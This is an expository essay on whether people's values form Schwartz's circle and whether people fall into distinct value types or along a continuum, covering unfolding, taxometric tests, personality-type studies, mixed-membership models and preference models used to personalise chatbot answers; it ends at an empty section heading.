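If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, any outside variable's correlation with a value at angle θ follows a wave, A × cos(θ − φ), where φ is the direction of the highest correlation and A is its size. For example, if the ten values are evenly spaced and an attitude correlates most strongly with universalism, at 0.30, its correlation should be 0.24 with self-direction and benevolence, 0.09 with stimulation and tradition, −0.09 with hedonism and conformity, −0.24 with achievement and security, and −0.30 with power.

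Agreeableness fits this pattern at its two ends. In the meta-analysis of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi cite, its correlation with benevolence was 0.59 for both centred and raw scores. Its correlation with power was −0.57 for centred scores but only −0.25 for raw ones, so the middle of the wave is at about 0 with centred scores and about 0.17 with raw ones. Centring may therefore account for part of the symmetry. Two values can't show whether the correlations change smoothly in between, so a test has to compare the correlations for all ten values with the predicted curve.

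### One circle, two societies

The same two coordinates show why a circle of values doesn't settle whether people form groups. In one society, people could be spread evenly around a ring at a distance of 1 from the centre, so that every mixture of priorities is equally common and there are no groups. In another, everybody could belong to one of four equally large camps, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with nobody in between.

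In both societies, each coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The correlation between any two values therefore depends only on the angle between them, and is 0.81 for neighbours among the ten values and −1 for opposites. Since both societies have the same table of correlations, multidimensional scaling produces the same perfect circle for both.

The circle rules out a few kinds of population. If people formed only two camps, at opposite points on the circle, every correlation between values would be 1 or −1 and the map would shrink to two points. But three camps of equal size, spaced evenly around the circle, are enough to produce all of it.

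The lack of a continuum among values also doesn't imply that people fall into separate groups. If the ten values were completely uncorrelated and people's scores on each followed a bell curve, the values would not form a circle, but people would still form a single smooth cloud.

People's priorities can also differ with age while the values keep largely the same order around the circle in every age group. Borg, Hertel and Hermann found this in *Age and Personal Values*, which compared age groups in two representative surveys. They had expected older people to be closer to conservation and self-transcendence.

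### Does the circle hold inside a single person?

A correlation across people is weak evidence of how any one person ranks their values. Suppose everybody rates benevolence two points above universalism. The correlation is 1, so the two values share a point on the map, but no individual considers them equally important. Schwartz's theory is about conflicts within a person, and it predicts that each person will give similar importance to neighbouring values and different importance to opposite ones.

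*Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) credits Gollan and Witte (2014) and Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015) with the first tests of this in adults. Gollan and Witte constructed ten ideal profiles, one for each value. Each profile scores its own value 1 and the opposite value −1, and the other scores follow a wave between them. They calculated the rank correlation between a person's scores and each ideal profile, and kept the highest correlation. If it was below 0.50, they judged that the circle represented the person poorly.

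This cutoff is lenient because, even if a person's ten scores were in random order, the best of the ten correlations would reach 0.50 about a third of the time. The share of people who pass is informative only if it is well above a third.

Collins and colleagues used the same method with 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12, who watched short animations and picked those most and least like themselves. They report that the circle appeared in individual children as well as in the whole sample, whose map had a Stress of 0.16. But for that map, the program started from a layout with every item already in its predicted region. The program could move the items, but starting there makes it easier to end up near the predicted circle.

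### Unfolding

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map. It starts by turning each rating into a dissimilarity between a person and a value, usually by subtracting the rating from the top of the scale. Someone who rates stimulation 6, self-direction 5 and tradition 2 on a six-point scale has dissimilarities of 0, 1 and 4. The program then looks for positions that minimise

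Σₚ Σᵥ (dₚᵥ − b × δₚᵥ)²

where dₚᵥ is the distance on the map between person p and value v, δₚᵥ is the dissimilarity, and b is a scaling factor. The person in the example should end up close to stimulation and far from tradition. If people's priorities follow the theory, the values form a circle with the people inside it.

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found such circles in all five of their samples, which ranged from 69 British students to 2,261 residents of Britain. This is stronger evidence than a map of correlations because, as Borg and Bardi explain, the unfolding model implies a correlation circle, but that circle can also appear when individuals don't fit the model.

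The circular shape of these maps is less impressive, though. Borg and Bardi warn that subtracting the ratings from a number much larger than the top of the scale leads to a trivial solution. With 100 in place of 6, ratings of 6 and 1 become dissimilarities of 94 and 99, so everyone is about equally far from every value. The best map then places the values in a circle and bunches all the people at its centre, whatever they answered.

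Centring, which the 2015 study used, has a mild form of the same effect, because it adds each person's mean rating to all of their dissimilarities. For someone whose ratings run from 2 to 6 with a mean of 4, the dissimilarities change from 0–4 to 4–8. Borg and Bardi therefore repeated the analysis with raw ratings. This analysis needed a third dimension, which reflected how high each person's ratings were overall, but the values still formed a circle on a flat plane within the three-dimensional space. The order of the values around the circle is also hard to explain as an artefact, since the trivial solution doesn't favour any particular order.

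Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, applied unfolding to 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from seven cultural groups. In every sample, the map fitted better than maps of randomly shuffled answers. This is a weak test, since a map could pass it merely because most children like kindness and dislike power. The positions of the values are stronger evidence. Across the 13 maps, a value could have fallen in the region opposite its own in 130 cases, but this happened only once, when self-direction fell among the conservation values in the map for young Swiss children. Values fell in a neighbouring region in 4 of 260 possible cases. However, the program again started from the theoretical circle, and some maps mixed self-transcendence with conservation.

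Unfolding also gives each person a misfit score, which measures how badly the map reproduces their priorities. Daniel and colleagues found that misfit was lower in older samples, and that children with higher misfit changed their values more afterwards. The average correlation between misfit and later change was between 0.29 and 0.40 when misfit was measured against the map of the children's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when it was measured against the theoretical circle. Daniel and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting priorities are more likely to change them. Careless answers could produce the same result, since a child who answers at random will fit the map badly the first time and give different answers the next.

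### Values in everyday actions

Questionnaires measure values in general, but people experience conflicts between values when they act. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) repeatedly asked 374 people during their daily lives about the values behind what they were doing, collecting data on 13,873 actions, or about 37 per person. The circle appeared in freely chosen actions but not in unchosen ones. This supports Schwartz's explanation that the circle arises from trade-offs, since people can trade one value off against another only when they have a choice.

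The values that mattered most in these actions often differed from the ones people rated highest on a questionnaire. The circle can therefore show which values conflict without predicting which one a person will act on in a given situation.

In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) separated four structures that earlier work had often treated as one. They analysed general values and values in everyday actions, each both between people and within individuals. In three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, all four structures were stable over time and agreed with the circle "to some degree". They regard the structure of a person's own actions as the most accurate test of the theory. On that view, most of the evidence for the circle is indirect, because it comes from comparing different people's answers to questionnaires.

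### Why clusters resemble regions of the circle

The circle does make some value profiles much rarer than others. *Archetypical value profiles in values research* notes that, in theory, the circle limits the number of possible profiles. In the ideal case above, where ten values are evenly spaced and every profile follows the wave exactly, only 20 of the 3,628,800 ways to rank them can occur. Somebody who puts universalism first, for instance, must put power last. Real people deviate from the wave, so many more orders occur, but rankings that put opposite values together at the top should be unusual.

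As a person's direction on the circle turns, the ranking changes only once every 18 degrees, when four or five pairs of values swap places at once. Each of the 20 orders therefore covers an 18-degree arc. People can be anywhere within an arc or right at its edge, so the orders are not 20 types of people.

A clustering algorithm applied to such a population will cut the circle into larger arcs. The average member of each cluster will rate some neighbouring values high and the opposite ones low, so a researcher will naturally name the cluster after a region of the circle. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, named clusters "growth" and "social focus" after two halves of Schwartz's diagram. The strong and moderate forms of these clusters lie in the same direction from the centre, but at different distances.

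*Value profiles of emerging adults* used latent profile analysis and found four profiles that "reflected the theoretical structure of values", whether it used the ten values or the four higher-order groups. This supports the circle, but it is poor evidence of four types, because people spread evenly around the circle would give the same result. A cluster that contradicted the circle would be more informative, such as a large group of people who consistently put both power and universalism first, if response style couldn't explain it.

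Archetypal analysis finds a few extreme profiles, called archetypes, and describes each person as a weighted mixture of them, without dividing the circle into separate groups. Someone halfway between two archetypes is described as half of each, whereas k-means would assign that person to a single cluster. *Interpreting value changes across countries using archetypes as anchor points* applied the method to European Social Survey data from 29 countries and reports that the archetypes were stable over time, so changes in a country's values appear as movement towards one archetype or another.

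## Do people fall into value types or spread over a continuum?

Researchers can agree on the averages of values and the correlations between them and still disagree about whether people fall into distinct types or vary continuously. Psychologists have long debated the same question about personality, and much of the relevant evidence comes from personality research.

### The case for types

Types can capture combinations that averages hide. Suppose half of a country cares a lot about tradition, half cares a lot about equality, and the two are unrelated. A new party wins 60% of the people who care about both and 10% of everybody else. If a researcher predicts support by adding up a separate effect for each value, the best estimates are 47.5% for people who care about both, 22.5% for those who care about one, and −2.5% for those who care about neither. It is easier to say that the party appeals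 to one type of person. The researcher could also add a term for the combination, but ten values form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and it is hard to know in advance which matter.

Types also have a plausible origin. Ruscio and Wang explain in *Taxometric Analysis* that separate categories can arise when one specific cause is either present or absent, or when several causes together push a person over a threshold. A strict religious upbringing might create a category this way. Churches, parties and schools teach values as a package, so their members may combine values that outsiders would not. Members who reject part of the package may also leave or change their minds, so few would remain who accept only part of it.

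### The case for a continuum

Ruscio and Wang connect continuous variation with several causes whose effects add up. Temperament, parents, friends, schooling, age and many chance events probably all affect how much a person cares about tradition. If there were 100 independent influences, each equally likely to add or subtract one point, about 96% of people would have totals between −20 and 20. The most common total would be 0, with no gap near the middle.

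Even one large cause can split people into two groups without leaving a gap between their scores. If a strict upbringing raised half the population's tradition scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the combined scores would still form a single hump, because two bell curves of equal size and width form two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A smooth distribution is therefore weaker evidence against types than it seems.

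Continuous scores also keep information that types discard. Replication Index's *32 Personality Types* (2019) gives the example of splitting people at the median height and weight into body types such as "tall-heavy" and "tall-light". Two people whose heights differ by a centimetre can then belong to different types, while the shortest and tallest "tall" people count as equally tall. Median splits would give 32 types from five personality traits and 1,024 from ten values.

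If tradition scores follow a bell curve and we keep only whether each person is above or below the median, this label correlates with the original score at 0.80. An attitude that depends linearly on tradition, and correlates with it at 0.50, would correlate with the label at only 0.40. The share of the attitude's variance that tradition explains would fall from 25% to 16%. If the population really consisted of two types, the label might lose nothing except measurement error.

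### Differences in degree and in kind

In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) start from existing groups, such as psychiatric diagnoses or attitude groups, and ask whether they reflect categories or dimensions. Groups are category-like if their members are alike and the groups differ in kind, and dimension-like if members vary within each group and the groups differ only in degree. Similarity within groups and the type of difference between them are separate conditions, so a structure can also be a hybrid. The examples in the table are invented.

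| | Members vary | Members are alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups differ in amount** | Dimension-like: "moderately" and "very" traditional people, with every shade in both groups | Hybrid: people at exactly three levels of regard for tradition, with nobody between them |
| **Groups differ in kind** | Hybrid: religious and secular people with different ideals, each held with anything from mild to intense conviction | Category-like: two sects, each with a fixed creed that all its members accept |

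De Boeck and colleagues treat being category-like as a matter of degree and propose a formal way to measure it. They illustrate this with attitudes to capital punishment, personality disorders and stages of cognitive development. Value clusters could also be somewhat category-like, so whether people fall into types or along a continuum may not be an either-or question.

Whether two groups differ in kind also depends on how many dimensions we consider. Among the European clusters, the "growth" and "social focus" groups both rate self-transcendence highly and differ mainly in how much they favour openness over conservation. A person could move from one group to the other in small steps along that dimension, even though the groups sound like different kinds of people because their members put different values first.

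Latent profile analysis cannot test whether a group's members are alike in this sense, because it represents variation along a common dimension by adding more groups.

### How an even spread produces two convincing groups

If people are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on some value, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0.5. The total variance is 1/12. Each half is also evenly spread, with width 1/2, so the variance within it is (1/2)²/12 = 1/48, a quarter of the total. The two clusters therefore explain 75% of the variance, although the population has no groups.

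With k clusters, each has a width of 1/k, and the formula is

share of variance explained = 1 − 1/k²

Three clusters explain 89%, four 94% and five 96%. If people instead follow a bell curve, the best two clusters explain 64%.

The two clusters in the even spread also have very different averages, 0.25 and 0.75, which are about 3.5 within-cluster standard deviations apart. A significance test would easily confirm the difference, but the result would be meaningless because the algorithm splits the data so that the clusters differ.

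A population with a real gap would give a higher figure. If half the people were spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 and the other half from 0.75 to 1, two clusters would explain 96%. But five clusters also explain 96% in the population without a gap. The percentage therefore means little unless a researcher compares it with the result of the same analysis on a population without groups.

### Taxometric tests

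Taxometric analysis makes that comparison. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed it from the 1960s onwards, partly to test whether people prone to schizophrenia form a distinct class, or taxon. It looks for patterns that two groups would produce and a continuum would not, instead of fitting groups and judging them afterwards.

One procedure, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), could test whether strongly traditional people form a taxon, using everyone's scores for tradition and conformity. It sorts people by tradition, cuts the list at one point after another, and at each cut subtracts the average conformity of the people below from that of the people above.

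The next table compares two invented populations. In the first, half the people form a taxon with an average conformity of 5, and the other half average 2. Everybody in the taxon scores higher on tradition than anybody outside it, and tradition and conformity are uncorrelated within each half. In the second, tradition follows a bell curve, and conformity rises by one point on average for every standard deviation of tradition.

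| People below the cut | Difference in conformity, two groups | Difference in conformity, continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

With two groups, the difference peaks where the cut separates them. With a continuum, it is smallest in the middle.

Another procedure, MAXEIG, needs at least one more value, such as security. It moves along the sorted list in overlapping windows and measures how strongly conformity and security vary together within each window. They vary together strongly in windows that contain both groups, because members of the taxon score higher on both values, and hardly at all in windows that contain only one group. Two groups therefore produce a peak again, while a continuum produces a roughly flat line. A third procedure, L-Mode, combines all the values into one factor and checks whether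 the distribution of people's scores on it has one hump or two.

Real curves are rarely this clear, and for years researchers judged them by eye. Skewed scores can make a continuum look like two groups, so some of them probably saw types that weren't there. In 2007, Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a comparison with artificial data. The computer generates one population with two groups and another with a continuum, and gives both the same sample size, score distributions and correlations as the real data. It then runs the same procedures on all three. The Comparison Curve Fit Index measures which artificial population gives the more similar curve:

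index = distance from continuum curve / (distance from continuum curve + distance from two-group curve)

An index near 0 supports a continuum, and one near 1 supports two groups. Researchers commonly read an index below 0.45 as evidence for a continuum, one above 0.55 as evidence for two groups, and anything in between as ambiguous. Ruscio and Wang demonstrate the method on 600 artificial cases, a quarter of them in a taxon. The index was 0.93 for MAMBAC, 0.88 for MAXEIG and 0.87 for L-Mode, an average of 0.89.

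Taxometric analysis is better than the usual clustering criteria at deciding whether groups exist, because a continuum is one of its possible results. It can also detect groups that overlap too much to produce two peaks in the distribution. Ruscio and Wang recommend a sample of at least 300 people, a taxon with at least 50 members that makes up at least 10% of the sample, and groups that differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each variable. Correlations between variables within a group should average no more than 0.30.

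Value surveys easily meet some of these conditions. They have thousands of respondents and offer six answer options, more than the recommended minimum of four. But neighbouring values may correlate at more than 0.30 within a group, and some proposed groups are small. Two of the six European classes contain only 9% and 5% of the population. Ruscio and Wang add that doing especially well on some conditions can make up for falling short on another.

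A more serious problem is that taxometric analysis compares a continuum with exactly two groups, whereas most value typologies have between four and eight. If a society consisted of four camps spaced evenly around Schwartz's circle, both models would be wrong, and the index would show only which model's curves were more similar to the data's. A researcher could test one camp against everybody else, but the second group would then be a mixture of three camps.

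### What taxometric studies have found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Findings supporting a continuum outnumbered those supporting distinct categories by five to one. None of the 17 subject areas favoured categories overall, and studies of mental disorders were no more likely to find them than studies of normal variation. The most plausible categories were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia.

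In the same meta-analysis, Haslam and colleagues compared these findings with 185 others from studies that had not used the index. After they controlled for subject area, studies with the index were 4.88 times as likely to find a continuum as those without it. They infer that many of the early types were spurious. The two sets of studies may differ in other ways, but such a large gap is a good reason to distrust types that researchers identified only by looking at curves.

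These results make value types less likely, though they don't test them directly. Haslam and colleagues count response styles as well as personality as normal variation, so clusters of people who answer high or low on everything are probably slices of a continuum. A few of the studies are closer to values. Denson, Iyer and Lickel (2010) found that explicit prejudice varies by degree, and Beller and Kröger (2017) applied the method to religious fundamentalism among young people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. But prejudice and fundamentalism each concern one part of a person's outlook, while a value type is a combination of priorities. People could vary by degree in prejudice and still fall into distinct groups by how they combine, for example, security, freedom and care.

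The five-to-one ratio is also not the probability that any particular set of value groups is unreal. Psychologists choose what to test, often because somebody has claimed that a type exists. Institutions may well shape values more than they shape traits such as anxiety. If so, types would be more common among values, but showing this would require a test that could also have found a continuum.

### Four personality types

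The closest parallel to the value typologies is a study of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. (Openness here means curiosity and imagination, not Schwartz's openness to change.) *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (Gerlach, Farb and colleagues, 2018) used questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people in four data sets. It fitted a mixture of bell-shaped groups to the data, as latent profile analysis does.

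According to Northwestern University's *Personality types are real after all* (2018), a first attempt with standard clustering gave 16 types. William Revelle, a personality psychologist on the team who had believed there were no types, thought this was ridiculous. Gerlach and colleagues began their published analysis with 13 clusters, the number that conventional criteria suggested. They then checked whether each cluster lay in a region that held more people than the same region in a randomized version of the data, and four did. They describe the others as spurious and warn against applying clustering algorithms blindly to large data sets.

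Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, list the average scores of the four clusters, in standard deviations from the general average.

| Cluster | Main features |
|---|---|
| Average | Within 0.60 of the general average on all five traits |
| Role model | Neuroticism −0.70; conscientiousness 0.78; agreeableness 0.62; extraversion 0.52 |
| Reserved | Openness −0.77; neuroticism −0.54 |
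| Self-centred | Extraversion 0.70; openness −0.75; agreeableness −0.56; conscientiousness −0.44 |

All four centres are within one standard deviation of the general average on every trait, and people in the same cluster vary a great deal. Ones and Wiernik conclude that the clusters are what Revelle called "lumps in the batter" rather than types. Gerlach and colleagues saw no obvious clusters when they plotted the data in one or two dimensions, apart from a peak at the centre. Ones and Wiernik also note that two of the clusters appeared in only three of the four data sets.

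Correlated traits can create lumps, or unusually common combinations of scores, even when people don't fall into distinct groups. If two traits follow a single smooth bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.30, 32% more people will be near the point one standard deviation above average on both than if the traits were unrelated. With three such traits, the excess at the corresponding point is 98%. Ones and Wiernik give this explanation for the lumps that Gerlach and colleagues found. For example, conscientious people are also more likely to be agreeable, so that combination is common. How much of the result this explains depends on how strongly the five scores were correlated in Gerlach and colleagues' data.

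In 2019, Jan-Philipp Freudenstein and three colleagues published a critique questioning whether the four types were robust and whether they covered everyone. They noted that only 42% of respondents belonged to exactly one type, and their own analyses of additional data sets produced more than four clusters. According to Ulm University's *New matters arising in Nature Human Behaviour*, they urged practitioners to keep to dimensional assessment.

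Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, accepted the 42% and agreed that practitioners should avoid typologies. They attributed the extra clusters to shorter questionnaires, which measure traits less precisely. Shortening the questionnaire in their own reference data had similarly increased the number of clusters. They also denied that types have to include everybody. They could assign 98% of the people within 0.8 of a type's centre (in standardised scores) to just one type, but only 5% of all respondents were that close to any centre.

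The reply reasonably defends the claim that some combinations of traits are unusually common. Up to 75% more people were found around the "reserved" type than in randomized data. But the reply does not defend most of what people usually expect of a typology. If 95% of respondents are not close to any type, the types are unusually crowded points in a continuous space, and there is no reason to expect boundaries between them.

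Researchers could check value clusters for density in the same way, but they would need different comparison data. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to go together. If the comparison data broke that link, for instance by shuffling each value's scores among respondents, profiles that fit the circle would look unusually common even in a population without groups. A fairer comparison would use continuous artificial data that keep the correlations between values, as taxometric analysis does.

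### People as mixtures of types

Some political scientists keep the types but drop the assumption that each person belongs to only one. Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012), in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses*, give each person a share in each of K extreme profiles. The shares add up to 1. The probability that person i gives answer l to question j is then

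P(answer l) = gᵢ₁ × λⱼ₁(l) + … + gᵢ_K × λⱼ_K(l)

Here gᵢ₁ is the person's share in the first profile, and λⱼ₁(l) is the probability that someone entirely in that profile would give the answer. The person answers each question as if they had picked a profile at random, in proportion to their shares, and answered from it.

The model was fitted to the responses that 279 Americans gave in 1983 to 19 statements about equal opportunity, individual responsibility and free enterprise. A "conservative" profile accounted for 60.4% of the answers and a "liberal" profile for 37.3%. A third profile consisted largely of "can't decide" answers.

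A conservative has a 30% chance of agreeing that unequal chances are a big problem in America, and a 77% chance of agreeing that people who don't get ahead have only themselves to blame. For a liberal, the figures are 88% and 19%. In a mixed membership model, someone who is half of each has a 59% chance of agreeing with the first statement and a 48% chance of agreeing with the second, and so a 28% chance of agreeing with both. In a latent class model, someone who is equally likely to be a conservative or a liberal has only a 20% chance of agreeing with both, because both answers must come from the same profile. Mixed membership can therefore explain why some people combine answers that seem to belong to opposite camps.

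The two profiles share many values. In the conservative profile, 82% of answers agreed that society has a responsibility to ensure equal opportunity, as did 89% in the liberal profile. The profiles disagree much more about whether the country lives up to this ideal. The most likely answer probably differed between them on only five of the 19 statements, and the three clearest differences were all on statements about how things are. Political types may differ in their beliefs about the facts even when their values are similar, and researchers who use a questionnaire that mixes the two could mistake one kind of difference for the other.

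Mixed membership also lets a researcher estimate where people fall between types and a continuum. The model would be an ordinary latent class model if each person had a share of 1 in one profile. With just two profiles and people's shares spread evenly between them, it would describe a continuous line from one to the other. The estimates for the 279 Americans lie in between, and imply that two answers from the same person come from the same profile about 79% of the time. The figure would be 100% if each person belonged to a single type, and about 50% if everybody had the same mixture.

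With so few people, this estimate is rough. The model's starting assumption also slightly favoured people close to a single profile. Even the two main profiles depend on the choice of K, the number of profiles. With K = 2, one profile accounted for 97% of the answers, and liberals and conservatives appeared separately only with K = 3. A formal index of fit favoured K = 2, but Gross and Manrique-Vallier chose K = 3 because larger models kept the same two main profiles and added only tiny ones. They regard the choice between types and a continuum as largely pragmatic, depending on which description best shows the structure a researcher wants to study.

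### Mixed ideologies and polarisation

Draca and Schwarz applied a similar model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to a much larger sample. Computer scientists designed the model to find topics in documents. Draca and Schwarz treated each person as a document and each opinion as a word. The data were 82,338 responses from 17 countries in Europe and North America between 1989 and 2010. The 29 questions covered subjects such as abortion, immigration and trust in institutions.

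Draca and Schwarz settled on four types. Liberal Centrists and Conservative Centrists trust institutions, while Left Anarchists and Right Anarchists distrust parliament and big companies. Within each pair, the two types disagree on social issues. "Anarchist" here means only that they oppose existing institutions. To choose the number of types, Draca and Schwarz fitted models with one to ten types to 90% of the data, then checked how often each type's leading opinions occurred together in the other 10%. Three or four types did best, and four did better than three in two of the three survey waves.

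This check protects against types that fit only one sample. It doesn't show that there are four kinds of people, because it uses only pairs of opinions, and a population without separate groups can have the same pairwise correlations as one with them. The results also depend on the model, since factor analysis and k-means gave no clear centrist or socially liberal types from the same answers. Draca and Schwarz see this as an advantage of their method because it suits yes-or-no opinions better. In the method's favour, the four types hardly changed between waves, and broadly similar ones appeared in the European Social Survey.

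In the United States, the combined share of the two anarchist types rose from around 30% in the 1989–1993 wave to 50% in the 2005–2009 wave. In a mixed-membership model, this rise could mean either that a fifth of Americans switched completely from centrist to anarchist views, or that everyone moved a fifth of the way, which would be a general loss of trust.

To help tell these apart, Draca and Schwarz measured how concentrated each person's shares are, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the Gini index of inequality. The average was high, at about 0.75, but this is poor evidence that people are nearly pure types, because the model assumes in advance that shares are uneven. Four shares drawn at random from that assumption have an average Gini index of 0.76, when the index is scaled so that 1 means a single type. The survey answers can move the shares away from this starting point, but with fewer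 than 30 questions per person, the assumption may still influence them considerably. The rise in concentration in the United States is better evidence of change, since the assumption was the same in every wave.

### Archetypes and the people between them

Archetypal analysis, which researchers have used to track value change in Europe, also describes people as mixtures. It works directly on their scores instead of on the probabilities of their answers. The algorithm looks for archetypes z₁ to z_K and weights w that minimise

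Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (wᵢ₁ × z₁ + … + wᵢ_K × z_K)‖²

where xᵢ is person i's value profile. Each person's weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The archetypes must themselves be weighted averages of real people's profiles, so they usually lie at the edges of the data.

If people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two archetypes are at 0 and 1. Someone who scores 0.3 is a mixture of 70% the archetype at 0 and 30% the archetype at 1, and such mixtures reproduce every score exactly.

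Archetypes alone can't show whether people form types. They would be at 0 and 1 both if scores were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 and if half the population scored exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1. People's weights on the archetypes would differ, because they would be spread out in the first case and all 0 or 1 in the second.

Measurement error blurs this difference in real surveys. Gerlach and colleagues calculate that, on a trait measured with a typical reliability of 0.8, a person with an average score differs significantly from only 40% of respondents. Value scores based on two or three portraits are probably less reliable. Errors this large could scatter members of two distinct types across the space between them, so a smooth spread of weights would not prove that people's values form a continuum.

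## Do clusters or continuous models describe people's preferences better?

Models like the one fitted to the Swiss train passengers assume that each person has one of a few sets of weights, while other models let each person have their own. Researchers have compared how well the two kinds predict choices, and so far neither is consistently better. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about whether people form groups, because which model predicts best depends heavily on how many answers each person has given.

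### Latent class and mixed logit

Economists who study choices among products, routes and policies were the first to face this problem. Their models, like the model of the Swiss passengers, usually score an option by a weighted sum. They sum the option's features, such as travel time and fare, rather than how well it serves each value. The features are the same for everybody, but each person has their own weights. The logit rule, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options, then turns the scores into choice probabilities.

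A latent class model allows K sets of weights and gives each person one of them. A mixed logit model draws each person's weights from a continuous distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its average and spread. William Greene and David Hensher compared the two in 2003, using New Zealand drivers' choices among types of road. They argued that the latent class model has the advantage of not requiring the researcher to assume a shape for the distribution of weights.

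The assumed shape of the distribution of preferences can matter a great deal. Suppose half of a population gives thrift a weight of 0.2 and the other half gives it 0.8. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put about half the people between 0.3 and 0.7, where there is nobody. Using a bell curve in a mixed logit model therefore assumes there are no separate groups, much as using a latent class model assumes there is no continuum.

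*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. The proof lets the weights have any distribution, and if that distribution consists of a few separate points, mixed logit is a latent class model. The proof therefore doesn't favor continuous models over clusters.

Imai and colleagues use mixed logit to train language models on people's choices between two answers. They vary only the strength of preference, a single number that multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores. If the difference is 1, a strength of 0.5 gives the better answer a 62% chance of being chosen, and a strength of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore assumes that everyone agrees on which answer is better and differs only in how strongly they prefer it. It also draws a new strength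 for every comparison instead of one for each person, so it can't distinguish a mixture of decisive and indecisive people from a population in which everybody is sometimes decisive and sometimes not.

### Prototypes, low-rank models and latent positions

Many recent models of how people choose between chatbot answers have the same form, which Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, writes as shared features multiplied by each user's own weights. The main difference from the economists' models is that a neural network learns the features, so they don't have to correspond to anything that has a name. The chatbot models differ from one another in which weights they allow.

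| Model | What a person's weights can be |
|---|---|
| Unpersonalised Bradley-Terry model | The same as everybody else's |
| Cluster models, such as MaxMin-RLHF | One of K sets |
| PAL (Pluralistic Alignment framework) | A blend of K prototypes, in any proportions |
| LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) | A combination of a few shared scoring functions |
| VPL (variational preference learning) | Any point in a continuous space, estimated from the person's earlier choices |

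Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and there are two prototypes, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A cluster model can describe somebody who cares only about brevity or only about warmth. A blend can also describe somebody at (0.7, 0.3). If the blend's weights can take any value, as in Kang's general form, the model can also describe somebody at (1, −0.5), who dislikes warmth. VPL fits this form more loosely than the others because its network need not use a weighted sum to combine the person's position with the answer.

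A blend model can match a person to a single prototype, as a cluster model does, so it can always fit the answers used to build it at least as well as a cluster model with the same prototypes. A fair comparison therefore requires answers that were not used to build either model.

These models work only if users differ enough for the features to be learned. If everybody weighted brevity exactly twice as much as warmth, their choices would reveal only the sum 2 × brevity + warmth, and a model trained on them could be badly wrong about a newcomer who cared mostly about warmth. Kang proves that the users' weights must cover every direction that could change which answer is best for somebody. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise, the loss keeps growing. Users can meet this condition whether or not they form clusters.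 In this example, two types of user with different proportions would cover both directions, and so would a thousand users scattered between them.

### Groups that short rankings cannot reveal

Even with unlimited data, a model may be unable to recover the groups in a population. Suppose people only compare A with B. If half of them choose A 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A also wins 60% if the two halves choose it 80% and 40% of the time. Statisticians call a model like this unidentifiable because different mixtures of groups predict the same data.

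Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, study how long people's rankings must be to avoid this. Each of their groups follows the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person uses the logit rule to pick the first item from the whole list, then the second from the remaining items, and so on. Adapting a proof from 2016, they show that a mixture of k such groups is unidentifiable if the rankings contain 2k − 1 items or fewer. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four items, three groups at least six, and twelve groups at least 24.

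The proof uses groups that give every item but one the same score. The probability of a ranking then depends only on where that one item is placed, so a list of m numbers describes each group, with one number for each possible place. If m is less than 2k, the lists for any 2k such groups are linearly dependent, which means some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights aren't all zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two different mixtures with identical predictions. Some mixtures therefore can't be told apart, though others may still be recoverable from short rankings.

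Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equal groups, one ranking four answers ABCD and the other BADC. Separate comparisons of two or three answers would give the same results if the groups instead ranked them ABDC and BACD. A population without groups would also give these results if everybody preferred A and B to C and D but chose at random within each pair.

| | Half ABCD, half BADC | Half ABDC, half BACD | No groups |
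|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose C over D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A or B over C or D | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Of those who choose A over B, share who choose C over D | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last row separates the three populations using only two short questions, provided that the researcher knows which answers came from the same person. Everybody who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first population, but nobody does in the second. The 50% in the third column could come from random choices or from firm but unrelated opinions on the two pairs. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish these explanations.

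Value questionnaires link answers in this way because each respondent answers every item, and the Swiss survey linked nine choices to each passenger. The problem is worst for large collections of anonymous comparisons.

### Finding groups that somebody put there

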